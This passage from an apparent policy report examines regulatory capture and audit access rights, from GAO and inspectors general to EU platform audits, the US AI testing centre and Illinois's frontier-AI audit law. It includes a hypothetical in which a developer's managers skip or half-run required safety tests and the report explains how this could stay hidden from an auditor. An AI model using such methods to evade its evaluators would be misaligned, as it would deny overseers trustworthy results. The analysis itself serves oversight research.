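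The Federal Reserve has stronger protection from outside audits. A 1978 law lets GAO audit how the Fed supervises banks, which is why GAO could report on the failure of Silicon Valley Bank. The law excludes monetary policy, dealings with foreign central banks and governments, and internal discussions of either. Supporters of the exclusion fear that without it, legislators would order an audit whenever interest rates rose. In 2010 Congress let GAO audit the Fed's emergency lending, and the next year GAO reported weaknesses in how the Fed had handled conflicts of interest among its staff and contractors. Even in areas GAO may audit, its auditors generally may not disclose information that identifies a bank that is still open.

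### Inspectors general

The Inspector General Act of 1978 gave each inspector general access to all of their department's records. In 2010, however, the FBI began to withhold some files from the Justice Department's inspector general, including grand jury and wiretap material, arguing that other laws protected them. The department's lawyers largely sided with the FBI in 2015. Congress responded by passing the Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016, which requires agencies to hand over their records regardless of other laws, unless a statute expressly limits the inspector general's access.

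The heads of a few departments, including Justice and Defense, can still stop an inspector general's investigation to protect national security and certain other interests, although Congress must be told. Most inspectors general can demand documents from a private firm but can't force people outside the government to answer questions. An official who favoured a company and then left to work for it can therefore decline to be interviewed.

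Inspectors general also lose their access if they are dismissed. President Trump dismissed 17 of them in January 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Federal judge declines to reinstate eight inspectors general fired by Trump*. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, they learned of it from a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities", and their agencies cut off their access to buildings, devices and networks. Eight of them sued, including Phyllis Fong of the Department of Agriculture, whose office had audited Wildlife Services.

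The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons before removing an inspector general. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found that Trump had broken this rule when he fired inspectors general, but she refused to reinstate them. She wrote that losing 30 days of work was "not irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025). If she had reinstated them, the president could have given proper notice and dismissed them again a month later.

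Reyes suspended the rest of the case until the Supreme Court had ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter*. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse docket, she told both sides in July 2026, after that ruling, to prepare their requests for a final judgment, so the dismissed officials might still win back pay. Unlike the FTC statute, the Inspector General Act doesn't limit the president's reasons for a dismissal. It only requires him to explain the dismissal and wait, so even if the rule survives, it protects an inspector general for only a month.

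The dismissals didn't change the 2016 access rights, so a successor can still use them. But she knows that her predecessor was dismissed, and Congress can't easily tell whether a mild report reflects a well-run agency or a cautious author. Her staff's jobs may become less secure too. In March 2026 the board that hears federal employees' appeals decided that Congress can't restrict the president's power to remove a large class of lower-ranking officials, according to CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test of presidential power*. Two dismissed immigration judges have challenged the decision, and their lawyer says that the government's argument could extend to every civil servant.

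### Business secrets and bank examinations

Anyone may ask a federal agency for its records without giving a reason, under the Freedom of Information Act of 1966. The act doesn't cover private firms, so outsiders can use it to get a firm's information only if an agency holds that information and no exemption applies.

One exemption covers confidential commercial information. For decades, when an agency had required a firm to supply information, most courts let the agency withhold it only if release would probably cause the firm substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information in future. The Supreme Court rejected the competitive harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), which arose after the *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received in food stamp payments. The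 Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. Three justices would still have required some genuine harm to the owner.

If a paint company keeps its vapour readings private and gives them to the safety agency under a promise of secrecy, the agency may now refuse a worker's request for them even if no competitor could use them. An agency that is too friendly with the industry can make such promises freely, and so help to hide evidence of its own leniency. The worker can also cite a 2016 amendment, which bars agencies from withholding a record unless they foresee harm to an interest that the exemption protects. Lower courts have disagreed about what counts as harm in the case of business secrets.

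Congress can avoid the problem by deciding in advance that certain facts are public. Under the Clean Air Act, a company can't claim that its emissions data are a trade secret, so neither the company nor the agency decides whether the data are public.

A separate exemption covers reports on the examination, operation or condition of banks. It applies even when disclosure would cause no proven competitive harm, and courts have extended it to banks that have closed. Defenders of the exemption usually argue that a frank report could start a run on a sound bank, and that bankers would tell examiners less if they expected it to be published. Those are good reasons to keep a report secret for a time, but they are weaker ten years later, when secrecy may mainly protect the examiners. Federal rules also forbid a bank to publish its own confidential rating. The public learned of the unresolved warnings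 at Silicon Valley Bank because the Federal Reserve chose to release them after the bank had failed.

### Filming on farms

When official channels are closed, some people take a job at the operation and film it secretly. In 2008 the Humane Society of the United States released an undercover worker's footage of staff at a slaughterhouse in Chino, California, abusing cows too weak to stand. Federal meat inspectors had been working at the plant. The company recalled 143 million pounds of beef, a record at the time.

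Several states have made this kind of investigation a crime. Idaho passed its law in 2014, after an animal welfare group published film of workers beating cows at a dairy. The Idaho Dairymen's Association drafted the bill, which made it an offence to film farm operations without the owner's consent, or to lie to get in, get a job or see records. By the standards of Carpenter and Moss, a bill drafted by the industry it protects is unusually direct evidence of intent. But this evidence concerns a legislature rather than a regulator, and farmers have a legitimate interest in keeping strangers out.

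Courts have struck down much of this legislation under the First Amendment, which protects free speech, but they disagree about lying.

| State | Court and year | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Utah | District court, 2017 | Struck down the bans on filming and on lying to get in |
| Idaho | Appeals court, 2018 | Struck down the bans on filming and on lying to get in; upheld those on lying to obtain records, or to get a job with intent to harm the owner |
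| Iowa | Appeals court, 2021 | Upheld the ban on lying to get in; struck down a broad ban on lying in job applications |
| Kansas | Appeals court, 2021 | Struck down the main restrictions on investigators |
| North Carolina | Appeals court, 2023 | Barred the state from applying the law to newsgathering |
| Iowa (later laws) | Appeals court, 2024 | Upheld a narrower ban on lying with intent to harm, and extra penalties for trespassers who use cameras |

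An investigator who lies to enter a farm faces much greater legal risk in Iowa than in Idaho. Even where no special law applies, the owner can sue for trespass or for breach of an employee's duty of loyalty, although the damages may be small. ABC News reporters took jobs in a supermarket chain's shops and filmed there. The chain sued ABC and won more than $300,000, but an appeals court reduced the award to $2 in 1999.

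Undercover film has an advantage over an announced inspection because the operator doesn't know to clean up beforehand. But the investigator chooses the site and the clips, so the film can't show how common the abuse is.

### Audits and data access under the EU's Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give outside auditors access and publish their conclusions. These companies must also assess the serious risks their services create, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children, and try to reduce them. The European Commission can fine violators up to 6 percent of their worldwide annual turnover.

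Article 37 requires an independent audit at least once a year. The platform must give the auditor all relevant data, access to its premises and answers to its questions, and must not try to influence the result. Within three months of receiving the report, the platform must publish it with its own risk assessment and an account of what it has done about the auditor's recommendations. It may remove confidential information and details that would weaken security if published, but it must send regulators the full version and explain the cuts. This keeps the right to redact narrow, because regulators can check how the platform used it.

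The platform chooses and pays its auditor, which is the same weakness that Duflo and colleagues found in Gujarat. To limit the damage, the act bars auditors from auditing a platform if they sold it related services in the previous year, have already audited it for ten years in a row, or would take a fee that depends on the result. Similar limits did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest, and the European scheme has no routine re-measurement of a random sample of the auditors' work.

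Platforms published the first audit reports in late 2024, many of them written by large accounting firms. The auditors did find failures, which makes them look less deferential to their clients than the auditors in Gujarat. It is harder to tell what they measured, because reasonable protection of children has no numerical standard like the legal limit for particles in a boiler's smoke. Under the Commission's rules, the platform gives the auditor the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. The auditor need not accept them, but they are an obvious starting point.

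Article 40 gives researchers a way in that doesn't depend on an auditor. Its more ambitious part covers data that the public can't see:

1. A researcher applies to a national regulator. She has to show that she is independent of commercial interests, can keep the data secure, and needs them to study a systemic risk in the European Union or the measures taken against it.
2. The regulator in the country where the platform has its European base decides whether to approve her and sends the platform a request. For many of the largest platforms, that country is Ireland.
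3. The platform has 15 days to ask for a change, either because it doesn't have the data or because access would endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must propose an alternative.
4. The regulator decides.
5. The researcher must make her results public free of charge.

Under the American exemption, a successful confidentiality claim ends the request, while under Article 40 it starts a negotiation about how the researcher can see the data safely, perhaps in a secure room or with names removed. An Irish regulator might feel pressure to go easy on companies that employ many people in Dublin, much as American state bank examiners were more lenient when the local economy was weak. The detailed rules for these requests have applied only since October 29, 2025, so their track record is still short.

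Article 40 also lets qualifying researchers collect data that are already public, such as posts and their view counts, without going through a national regulator first. In December 2025 the Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, its first fine under the act. One of the three violations was that X had obstructed researchers, partly through terms of service that barred them from collecting public data automatically. The other two concerned its paid blue check marks and its archive of advertisements. Two months earlier, the Commission had reached a preliminary view that Meta and TikTok also made access to public data too burdensome.

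The case against X shows that the right has some force but that enforcement is slow. The Commission opened its investigation in December 2023 and fined X two years later, in 2025, too late to help a researcher who wanted to study an election in 2024. It published its preliminary findings against X in July 2024 without waiting for the first audit reports, which appeared months later.

Neither article gives outsiders access to the regulators' files. A researcher can use the act to study what a platform does, but if she suspects that a national regulator is being too lenient with the platform, she has to rely on that country's freedom-of-information law, its audit office or its courts.

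### Who may see and publish what

| Who | What they may see | Whose permission they need | Who may publish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US workplace safety inspector | Workplaces, equipment, specified records and staff in private | The owner's, or a judge's warrant | The government |
| US inspector in a closely regulated industry | Whatever a carefully limited statute lists | Nobody's, if the statute passes the *Burger* test | The government, within secrecy laws |
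| GAO | Agency records, but not the Fed's monetary policy | In practice the agency's, unless Congress applies pressure | GAO, usually without naming open banks |
| US inspector general | Her department's records, and documents from firms by subpoena | Nobody's, though a few department heads can stop an investigation | The inspector general, who can lose her job |
| Member of the public using the Freedom of Information Act | Records that an agency holds and no exemption covers | The agency's, or a court order | Anyone who receives them |
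| Undercover worker on a US farm | Whatever the job exposes | The employer's, often obtained by deception | The worker, at some legal risk in certain states |
| Auditor under the Digital Services Act | A platform's data, premises and staff | Nobody's once hired, but the platform does the hiring | The platform, which must publish and may redact |
| Vetted researcher under the Digital Services Act | Non-public data needed to study a systemic risk | A national regulator's | The researcher, who must publish |

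## Evidence of capture in AI policy and in the US testing agency

Researchers can compare thousands of decisions by bank and patent examiners, but very few by officials who deal with frontier AI developers, because most of the rules for those developers are new or still in draft. Researchers have therefore mostly studied how companies try to influence AI policy. They have found it much harder to meet Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof, which requires showing that a company changed a policy.

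### How companies try to influence officials

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with policy experts, conducted in January and February 2024. The experts included congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, mostly in the United States. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI models. The interviewer showed them a list of ways an industry can influence policy, invited additions, and asked which mattered most in AI.

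| Channel | What it involves | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through funding, jobs and computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding awkward facts and releasing flattering ones | 9 |
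| Cultural capture through status | Officials deferring to executives' prestige or technical reputation | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing journalists, for example through jointly hosted events | 7 |

Companies can set the agenda simply by telling officials that regulation would let China win the AI race. A company may also publish its own safety policy early, so that legislators start from it when they draft a law. One former congressional staffer said companies prefer to argue about technical details, which they know far better than officials do. One interviewee's example of information management was that OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models.

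Most of the experts did not think that companies had captured American policy on general-purpose AI, although many worried about the industry's influence. They also named 14 different goals for regulation, and without agreement on those goals, it is hard to tell whether a policy has moved away from the public interest. The sample was small and not random, and the counts show how often the experts mentioned a channel of influence, not how well it works.

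Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for the same kinds of influence in news reports. They sorted these into 27 "mechanisms of capture" under five headings: direct influence on policy, conflicting involvement (such as the revolving door), market influence, evading the law, and influence on knowledge and public debate. They applied the list to 100 articles. Twenty-five came from a pool collected by a group of experts who had been discussing capture every week. The other 75 were Reuters stories published around three international AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act.

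They found 249 instances. The most common kinds were attempts to shape public debate and evasions of existing law, such as copyright and privacy law. In 49 of the articles, they also found arguments used to justify the industry's position, most often that regulation stifles innovation or is red tape.

Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the experts' articles but only 3 percent of the Reuters ones, and the revolving door in 24 percent against 5 percent. The experts were looking for capture, so the Reuters sample better represents ordinary news. But ordinary news is a poor guide to lobbying, because reporters can quote a chief executive's speech much more easily than a conversation at a private dinner. Interviewees named lobbying as important in 13 of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews.

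The coding was also difficult. Two people read each article separately, and they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100. For 35 articles, their choices had nothing in common. They settled disagreements by discussion and dropped labels that one of them thought lacked evidence. This probably removed some mistakes, but another pair might have reached a quite different total.

A more basic problem is that a "mechanism" can be present without capture. A company that ignores copyright law may be breaking the law without influencing any regulator. An official's worry about competitiveness counts as a government "adopting industry framing", though the official may have formed that view independently. Birhane and colleagues found at least one mechanism in 64 of the 75 Reuters articles, which suggests that their method detects ordinary politics as well as capture. They say they did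 not measure how much capture occurs or how the mechanisms affect regulation, so their conclusion that policymakers should treat the situation as an emergency needs other evidence.

### Comments on proposed rules

Wagner's theory of information capture is about what companies send to agencies, much of which is public in the United States. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They discarded duplicates and comments shorter than two pages (mostly from individuals), which left 2,664. They used a language model to identify each comment's citations and compared different kinds of commenter, holding comment length equal.

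A typical business comment cited about four sources. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more than twice as many, and trade associations about 1.7 times as many. Universities cited research articles at roughly eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mainly on websites. Trade associations cited legal sources over three times as often as individual firms did. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which firms write informally and their associations supply the legal argument.

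The researchers had expected businesses to cite their own work more than others did, as an earlier study had found in public health, but they found no reliable difference. Thirty-eight of the 779 organisations accounted for 55 percent of all self-citations, and those 38 were of several kinds.

Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture. This is evidence against the simplest version of Wagner's theory, in which companies capture an agency by overwhelming it with studies. In Wei and colleagues' interviews, only one expert raised information overload. But comparing comments at equal length misses any overload caused by longer comments. Citations are also an imperfect measure of technical information, because a company can submit twenty pages of figures from its own systems that cite nothing and that nobody outside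 the company can check.

The study can't show whether any comment changed a rule, because many of the proposals have not yet led to one. Research on other subjects is mixed. Tran and colleagues cite work by Susan Webb Yackee and others that found that agencies respond to comments and that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that in about two thirds of the cases where an agency referred to a comment, it did not change the binding text. Agencies often discussed comments from well-funded groups in order to reject them, perhaps to protect the rule in court. A researcher who counted how often an agency mentioned a company would mistake some of those rejections for influence.

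Comparing successive drafts of a rule is a better test, because it shows what was removed. Birhane and colleagues cite critics of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, who say that each draft was weaker than the last until protections for human rights became optional. If they are right, the outcome did change, but to call it capture they would still have to show that the industry's requests caused the change, rather than legal doubts or pressure from governments.

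### Lobbying and campaign money

Companies have put more money into AI policy. The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120 percent in 2023, and industry hired 85 percent of them, according to a count by the campaign group Public Citizen that Wei and colleagues cite. In Brussels, 77 percent of the meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission registered that year were with industry.

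In its federal disclosures, OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on lobbying in 2023, $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Meta reported about $26 million in 2025, but its lobbyists also worked on privacy, competition and child safety, and companies do not have to report how much they spend on each subject. Adding up technology companies' totals would greatly exaggerate their spending on AI rules.

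Election money is easier to connect with a position on AI. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. The group said it raised $125 million that year. It announced that its first target would be Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill and was running for Congress. In February 2026 the AI developer Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards.

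Birhane and colleagues also list $1 million contributions to Donald Trump's campaign from Amazon, Google, Meta and Apple. The money actually went to his inauguration fund after he had won, so it could have earned goodwill but not helped to elect him. Apple's contribution came from its chief executive. Elon Musk, who owned an AI company, spent more than $250 million supporting Trump in 2024, but he also had interests in cars, rockets and social media, so his spending is weak evidence of an attempt to influence AI policy in particular.

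A campaign against the sponsor of a safety bill is good evidence of intent, but its effect is harder to find. If Bores's opponents succeed, another candidate takes the seat and may vote much as he would have. The larger effect could be on legislators in other states who decide not to propose a bill, but researchers would have no record of those decisions to count.

### The US government's testing centre

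The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISSI, must determine whether new AI systems are dangerous. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and, according to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026), shifted its emphasis from safety towards standards and innovation. It recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which includes the president's preferred term for AI.

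CAISI can't make rules, fine a company or demand a model. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models before release, and a later executive order asked developers to submit new models for voluntary review. Since companies can stop cooperating, the centre has a reason to avoid offending them. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, describes how the federal road safety agency, by comparison, crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and sets national standards.

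The centre gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The money Leading the Future received in 2025 would have funded the centre at that level for more than twelve years.

The centre used to publish some of its findings. In late 2024 it and the British institute released results from joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it judged less capable and less secure than American ones. It then stopped publishing, and in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why.

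CAISSI's leadership changed repeatedly during the same year. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. The head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the centre's parent institute, has also been acting director. In November two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

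### Capture, political control or neglect

The centre could look much like this if industry had captured it, if a president wanted to control it, or if Congress had forgotten about it.

| What happened | Industry capture | Political control | Neglect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A budget of $10 million | Possible, but OpenAI asked for more | Weak evidence, since the sum dates from the Biden years | Strong evidence |
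| Voluntary testing | Companies keep control of access | The president chose it | Congress has not passed a law requiring tests |
| A director fired within days | No known link to a company | Strong evidence | Hard to explain |
| No published evaluations | Companies avoid bad publicity | Officials avoid awkward findings | Nobody has time, or authority, to approve reports |
| Informal reporting to the White House | Only if the White House acts for the industry | Strong evidence, if the two sources are right | Hard to explain |

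The best direct evidence is for political control. Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026), so he would have a motive to keep alarming test results out of the news. The Super Intelligence Force coordinates federal AI policy and reports directly to him and his chief of staff. However, the White House told the Associated Press that he had asked his science advisers for a report on AI's risks. Defenders of the new arrangement also argue that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

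The centre had stopped publishing by August, while the former officials described the request to report to the White House as recent. If the request came later, the new reporting line can't have caused the halt, although the same people might have wanted both.

Neglect explains the budget better than either alternative. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the institute in 2024, when Biden was president and its stated purpose was still safety. With so little money and after several departures, a small staff might have kept testing and put off writing reports. But neglect usually causes a slow decline, and the reports stopped suddenly.

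The public evidence for industry capture is weaker. Publication serves the public interest on most accounts, so halting it is a clear shift away from that interest. However, no public evidence shows that a company asked for the halt. The centre's silence could help companies by keeping evidence from Congress, as in Laffont and Tirole's model, but that doesn't show that companies arranged it.

The industry could also have influenced the centre through the White House. Scott Kupor, who helps lead the new force, heads the government's personnel office and was previously a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz. If the firm's views now guide federal policy, political control of the centre would also be industry capture. Similarly, oil companies may have influenced the politicians whose wishes the Minerals Management Service followed. Kupor's old job shows a connection, but not that he or anyone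 else influenced what CAISSI publishes.

By August, OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support, ABC News reports. This doesn't rule out capture. A company that wanted a feeble tester would be unlikely to ask for this, but an industry can also want a well-funded agency that serves it. A government tester with access to secret intelligence could warn OpenAI about ways that criminals or foreign governments might misuse its models. A good test result would also reassure customers, and the company could cite it when arguing that US states don't need their own rules.

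The significance of OpenAI's support for a larger testing budget depends on what the money would buy. More staff to test models privately, at a company's invitation, would mainly serve the company. The money could instead fund tests that companies can't refuse, with published results, but clients seldom lobby for that kind of scrutiny. OpenAI's support for compulsory testing and publication would therefore be much better evidence of public spirit than its support for a larger budget.

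The centre's files may show who stopped publication, whether finished reports are waiting for approval, and whether the unpublished results concern American companies or only foreign ones. Its agreements with developers matter too, because a company with a right to block publication could have kept some results unpublished without lobbying anyone. Reporters have had to rely on two anonymous former officials, but the Commerce Department's inspector general and the GAO are both entitled to ask for these records.

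### Who gains from safety rules

People on opposite sides of the AI policy debate accuse each other of helping the industry capture regulation. Opponents of new rules say the largest companies will use them to keep out competitors. Supporters reply that the industry gains most from weak rules or none.

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues against new rules. He says people repeatedly marvel at an invention, come to fear it, and then pass laws that protect established firms. Following Stigler and Olson, he argues that the public is too dispersed to influence the details of technology law, so companies like Google and Facebook will shape the rules meant to restrain them. He adds that regulators can't predict where a technology is going and may lock in an early design. He would rely mostly on general law, such as liability for fraud and injury, because it applies to every company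 and so gives each one less to lobby over.

Compliance costs partly support this argument. Suppose a safety law costs every AI developer $5 million a year. That is 0.05 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion and 50 percent for one that takes in $10 million. The larger company might welcome the law because it burdens smaller competitors more. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want laws to require what they already do, so that they avoid new costs while their competitors have to catch up.

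Legislators can avoid much of this problem by exempting small developers. If the law covers only companies that spend at least $1 billion on training a model, the extra $5 million is at most 0.5 percent of that cost. For this reason, an economist in Wei and colleagues' study thought that regulatory barriers to entry hardly mattered at the frontier. But a growing company would still face the new cost just as it began to compete with the leaders. Companies can also lobby to widen the exemption. One interviewee described attempts to raise the computing threshold in the EU's AI Act so that the strictest rules would cover fewer models.

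The use of AI policy to affect competition came up in only three of the 17 interviews, while most interviewees feared weak rules or none. In early 2024, another expert doubted that companies were seeking protection from competitors, because the companies had yet to turn their models into a successful business. AI companies have since found many paying customers, so this argument is now less convincing.

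General law also leaves some harms without a remedy. An injured person has to identify the cause of the injury and prove it, and the company may hold the evidence. Courts mostly act after the damage is done, which helps little if the damage is very large. An industry can also lobby the legislature to exempt it from lawsuits.

Supporters of regulation worry more about corrosive capture, the kind that weakens rules or their enforcement. The interviews fit this concern better than they fit Dickinson's argument. Experts worried about exemptions for particular companies and about rules that move duties from developers to the businesses that use their models. Wei and colleagues add, citing press reports, that many companies support regulation much less in private than in public. One interviewee said that trade associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI.

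But weak rules can have other causes. Legislators may share Dickinson's doubts about predicting technology, and American legislation is hard to pass on any subject. If every missing law counts as evidence of capture, a legislature can disprove capture only by regulating. Wei and colleagues themselves warn against concluding that companies have already captured AI policy, and they note that accusations of capture can serve the accuser. Among the businesses they cite as making such accusations is Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in smaller AI companies.

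OpenAI's president and a firm that invests in start-ups have funded the same super PAC, while Anthropic, a direct competitor of OpenAI, has funded that PAC's opponents. This split makes the two arguments harder to judge. If rules mainly protected the leading companies, those companies should support them and smaller ones should object. If companies mainly wanted weak rules, nearly all of them should oppose regulation. Anthropic might expect to gain from rules that burden its rivals, or it might believe what it says about the danger. Its donation fits both explanations, so the text of the bills it supports is better evidence. A rule that Anthropic already meets and a newcomer can't afford would suggest self-interest. A rule that forced Anthropic to let in inspectors it didn't choose would be harder to explain that way.

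## Laws and proposals for auditing frontier AI developers

Anthropic and OpenAI supported an Illinois law that requires them to undergo an outside audit every year from 2028, according to the Daily Herald. The state House passed it unanimously, and only five senators voted against it. But the companies will choose and pay the auditors, so their support is weaker evidence of concern for the public than support for state-appointed inspectors would have been.

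### What the laws require

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois bill, SB 315, in July 2026. California and New York already had similar laws. In all three states, a large developer must publish a "framework" describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, report on each new model, and tell the state about serious incidents. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the thresholds are also similar. The laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and put heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York also sets a minimum of $100 million in computing costs.

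Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires independent audits, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that advocates pushed unsuccessfully for them in both states.

In September 2026 California passed two further laws, both on auditors. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate expert auditors as "independent verification organisations". AB 1405 creates a public registry that auditors must join before selling certain AI audits.

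| Measure | Who it covers | Who picks and pays the auditor | What the auditor may see | Who reads the report | Highest penalty | Start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | No audit | – | – | $1m per violation | January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | No audit | – | – | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | January 1, 2027 |
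| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | The developer | "All materials reasonably necessary" | The developer in full; the state and the public with redactions | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | Audits from January 1, 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Auditors that want a state designation | The assessed company may pay | Whatever the company agrees to | Whoever the contract names | Loss of designation | Criteria due by January 1, 2028 |
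| California AB 1405 | Auditors that sell certain AI audits | Usually the audited company | Whatever a contract or another law allows | The audited company | Removal from the registry and referral for enforcement | January 1, 2029 |
| EU AI Act | Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU | The European Commission picks the evaluator | Documents, the model and its source code | The Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15m if that is higher | Enforcement since August 2, 2026 |
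| EU code of practice | Companies that signed it, for their riskiest models | The company | Enough of the model to evaluate it | The company and the Commission | None of its own | 2025 |
| White House Accord | Six companies that signed it | No binding rule | No binding right | No binding duty to share it | None | Signed September 29, 2026 |

Illinois will require developers to hire auditors but will not license the auditors. California's SB 813 will regulate auditors but expressly lets companies go without an audit, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The agency must also consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers know the technology, but their employers share an interest in lenient criteria. However, technology trade associations opposed an earlier draft, according to a California State Assembly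 analysis, so the industry as a whole did not ask for the law.

AB 1405's revolving-door rule became weaker before the bill passed. The official summaries collected in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) show that an early draft barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version forbids them to seek or accept such a job only during the audit. An auditor can therefore still hope for an offer the month after the audit, much like the patent examiners who granted more patents to their future employers. The law does bar audits by anyone whose relationship with the company would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, but it is hard to prove that an auditor was hoping for a job. A longer ban, however, might have discouraged some of the few people with the right skills from becoming auditors.

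The European Commission is the only public body in the table that can choose the evaluator. It can demand documents from any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. It can also have its staff or independent experts evaluate the model if the documents don't settle whether the company is complying, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk across the EU. These provisions do not mention entering offices or questioning employees in private. The maximum fines are much larger than under the American laws. A developer with $20 billion in revenue faces a fine of up to $600 million in the EU, compared with up to $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

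The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for companies to show they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to have outside evaluators test their riskiest models. They may skip this testing if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. They may also skip it if they searched for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one, though the Commission then has to judge how thoroughly they searched.

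The White House Accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, but no court can enforce it. A company that falsely claimed in public to have kept its promises might still face action under ordinary laws against deceptive business practices.

### The Illinois audit in practice

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run ten tests of whether each new model could help someone make a biological weapon. To beat a competitor, managers release a model after six tests. Some months later, an auditor arrives with the rights that the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors.

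| Part of access | What the statute provides | How the problem could stay hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entry to premises | No separate right, though the developer may make the auditor read documents on site | The auditor sees a reading room and never meets the testing team |
| Records | All materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents | The developer makes the first decision about what is necessary, and may forbid notes and copies |
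| Technical systems | No mention, unless a model counts as "materials" | The auditor may be unable to run the missing tests |
| Private talks with staff | No mention | The engineer who knows about the missing tests has no meeting with the auditor |
| Publication | The developer publishes a summary and a redacted report within 30 days | The developer makes the redactions |

The auditor would probably notice the missing tests, because test records are plainly necessary for the audit. She would find it harder to spot a developer that ran all ten tests badly, for example by giving up after a few simple questions, because the files would look complete. To detect that, she would need to use the model or talk to the engineer.

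An engineer who told the auditor would be taking a risk. The act protects safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation to the state, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate, but not those who report to an outside auditor. Illinois's general whistleblower law might protect the engineer. The engineer could also go to the attorney general instead, but reporting an employer to the state is a much bigger step than answering an auditor's question.

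The developer may redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. Illinois officials receive only the redacted report, unlike regulators under the EU's Digital Services Act. The attorney general might obtain the full report in an investigation. The act exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to have one sometimes.

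The developer also writes most of the standard for the audit. Its framework must describe its approach to ten subjects, such as testing, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models internally, but the act sets no minimum level of safety. Because a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, one that promises ten tests and runs six is at greater risk of a fine than one that promises "appropriate testing" and runs two. Publishing the frameworks reduces this problem somewhat, because customers and journalists can compare them and ask why one is vague.

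Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. However, the developer can hire a friendlier auditor the next year, and the act does not limit how long it can keep the same auditor. Unlike the Gujarat reform, the act does not provide for random assignment of auditors, payment from a central pool or repeat measurements.

Anthropic was one of several parties whose concerns led to amendments, according to another Daily Herald article. Lawmakers clarified the auditor's qualifications, the contents of the audit and the protection of proprietary information, and delayed the effective date from 2027 to 2028. A company the law would regulate therefore helped shape it, but this does not establish capture. The state's emergency management agency and Senate Republicans also raised concerns, and the public has some interest in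 keeping dangerous technical details secret.

### Federal bills and pre-emption

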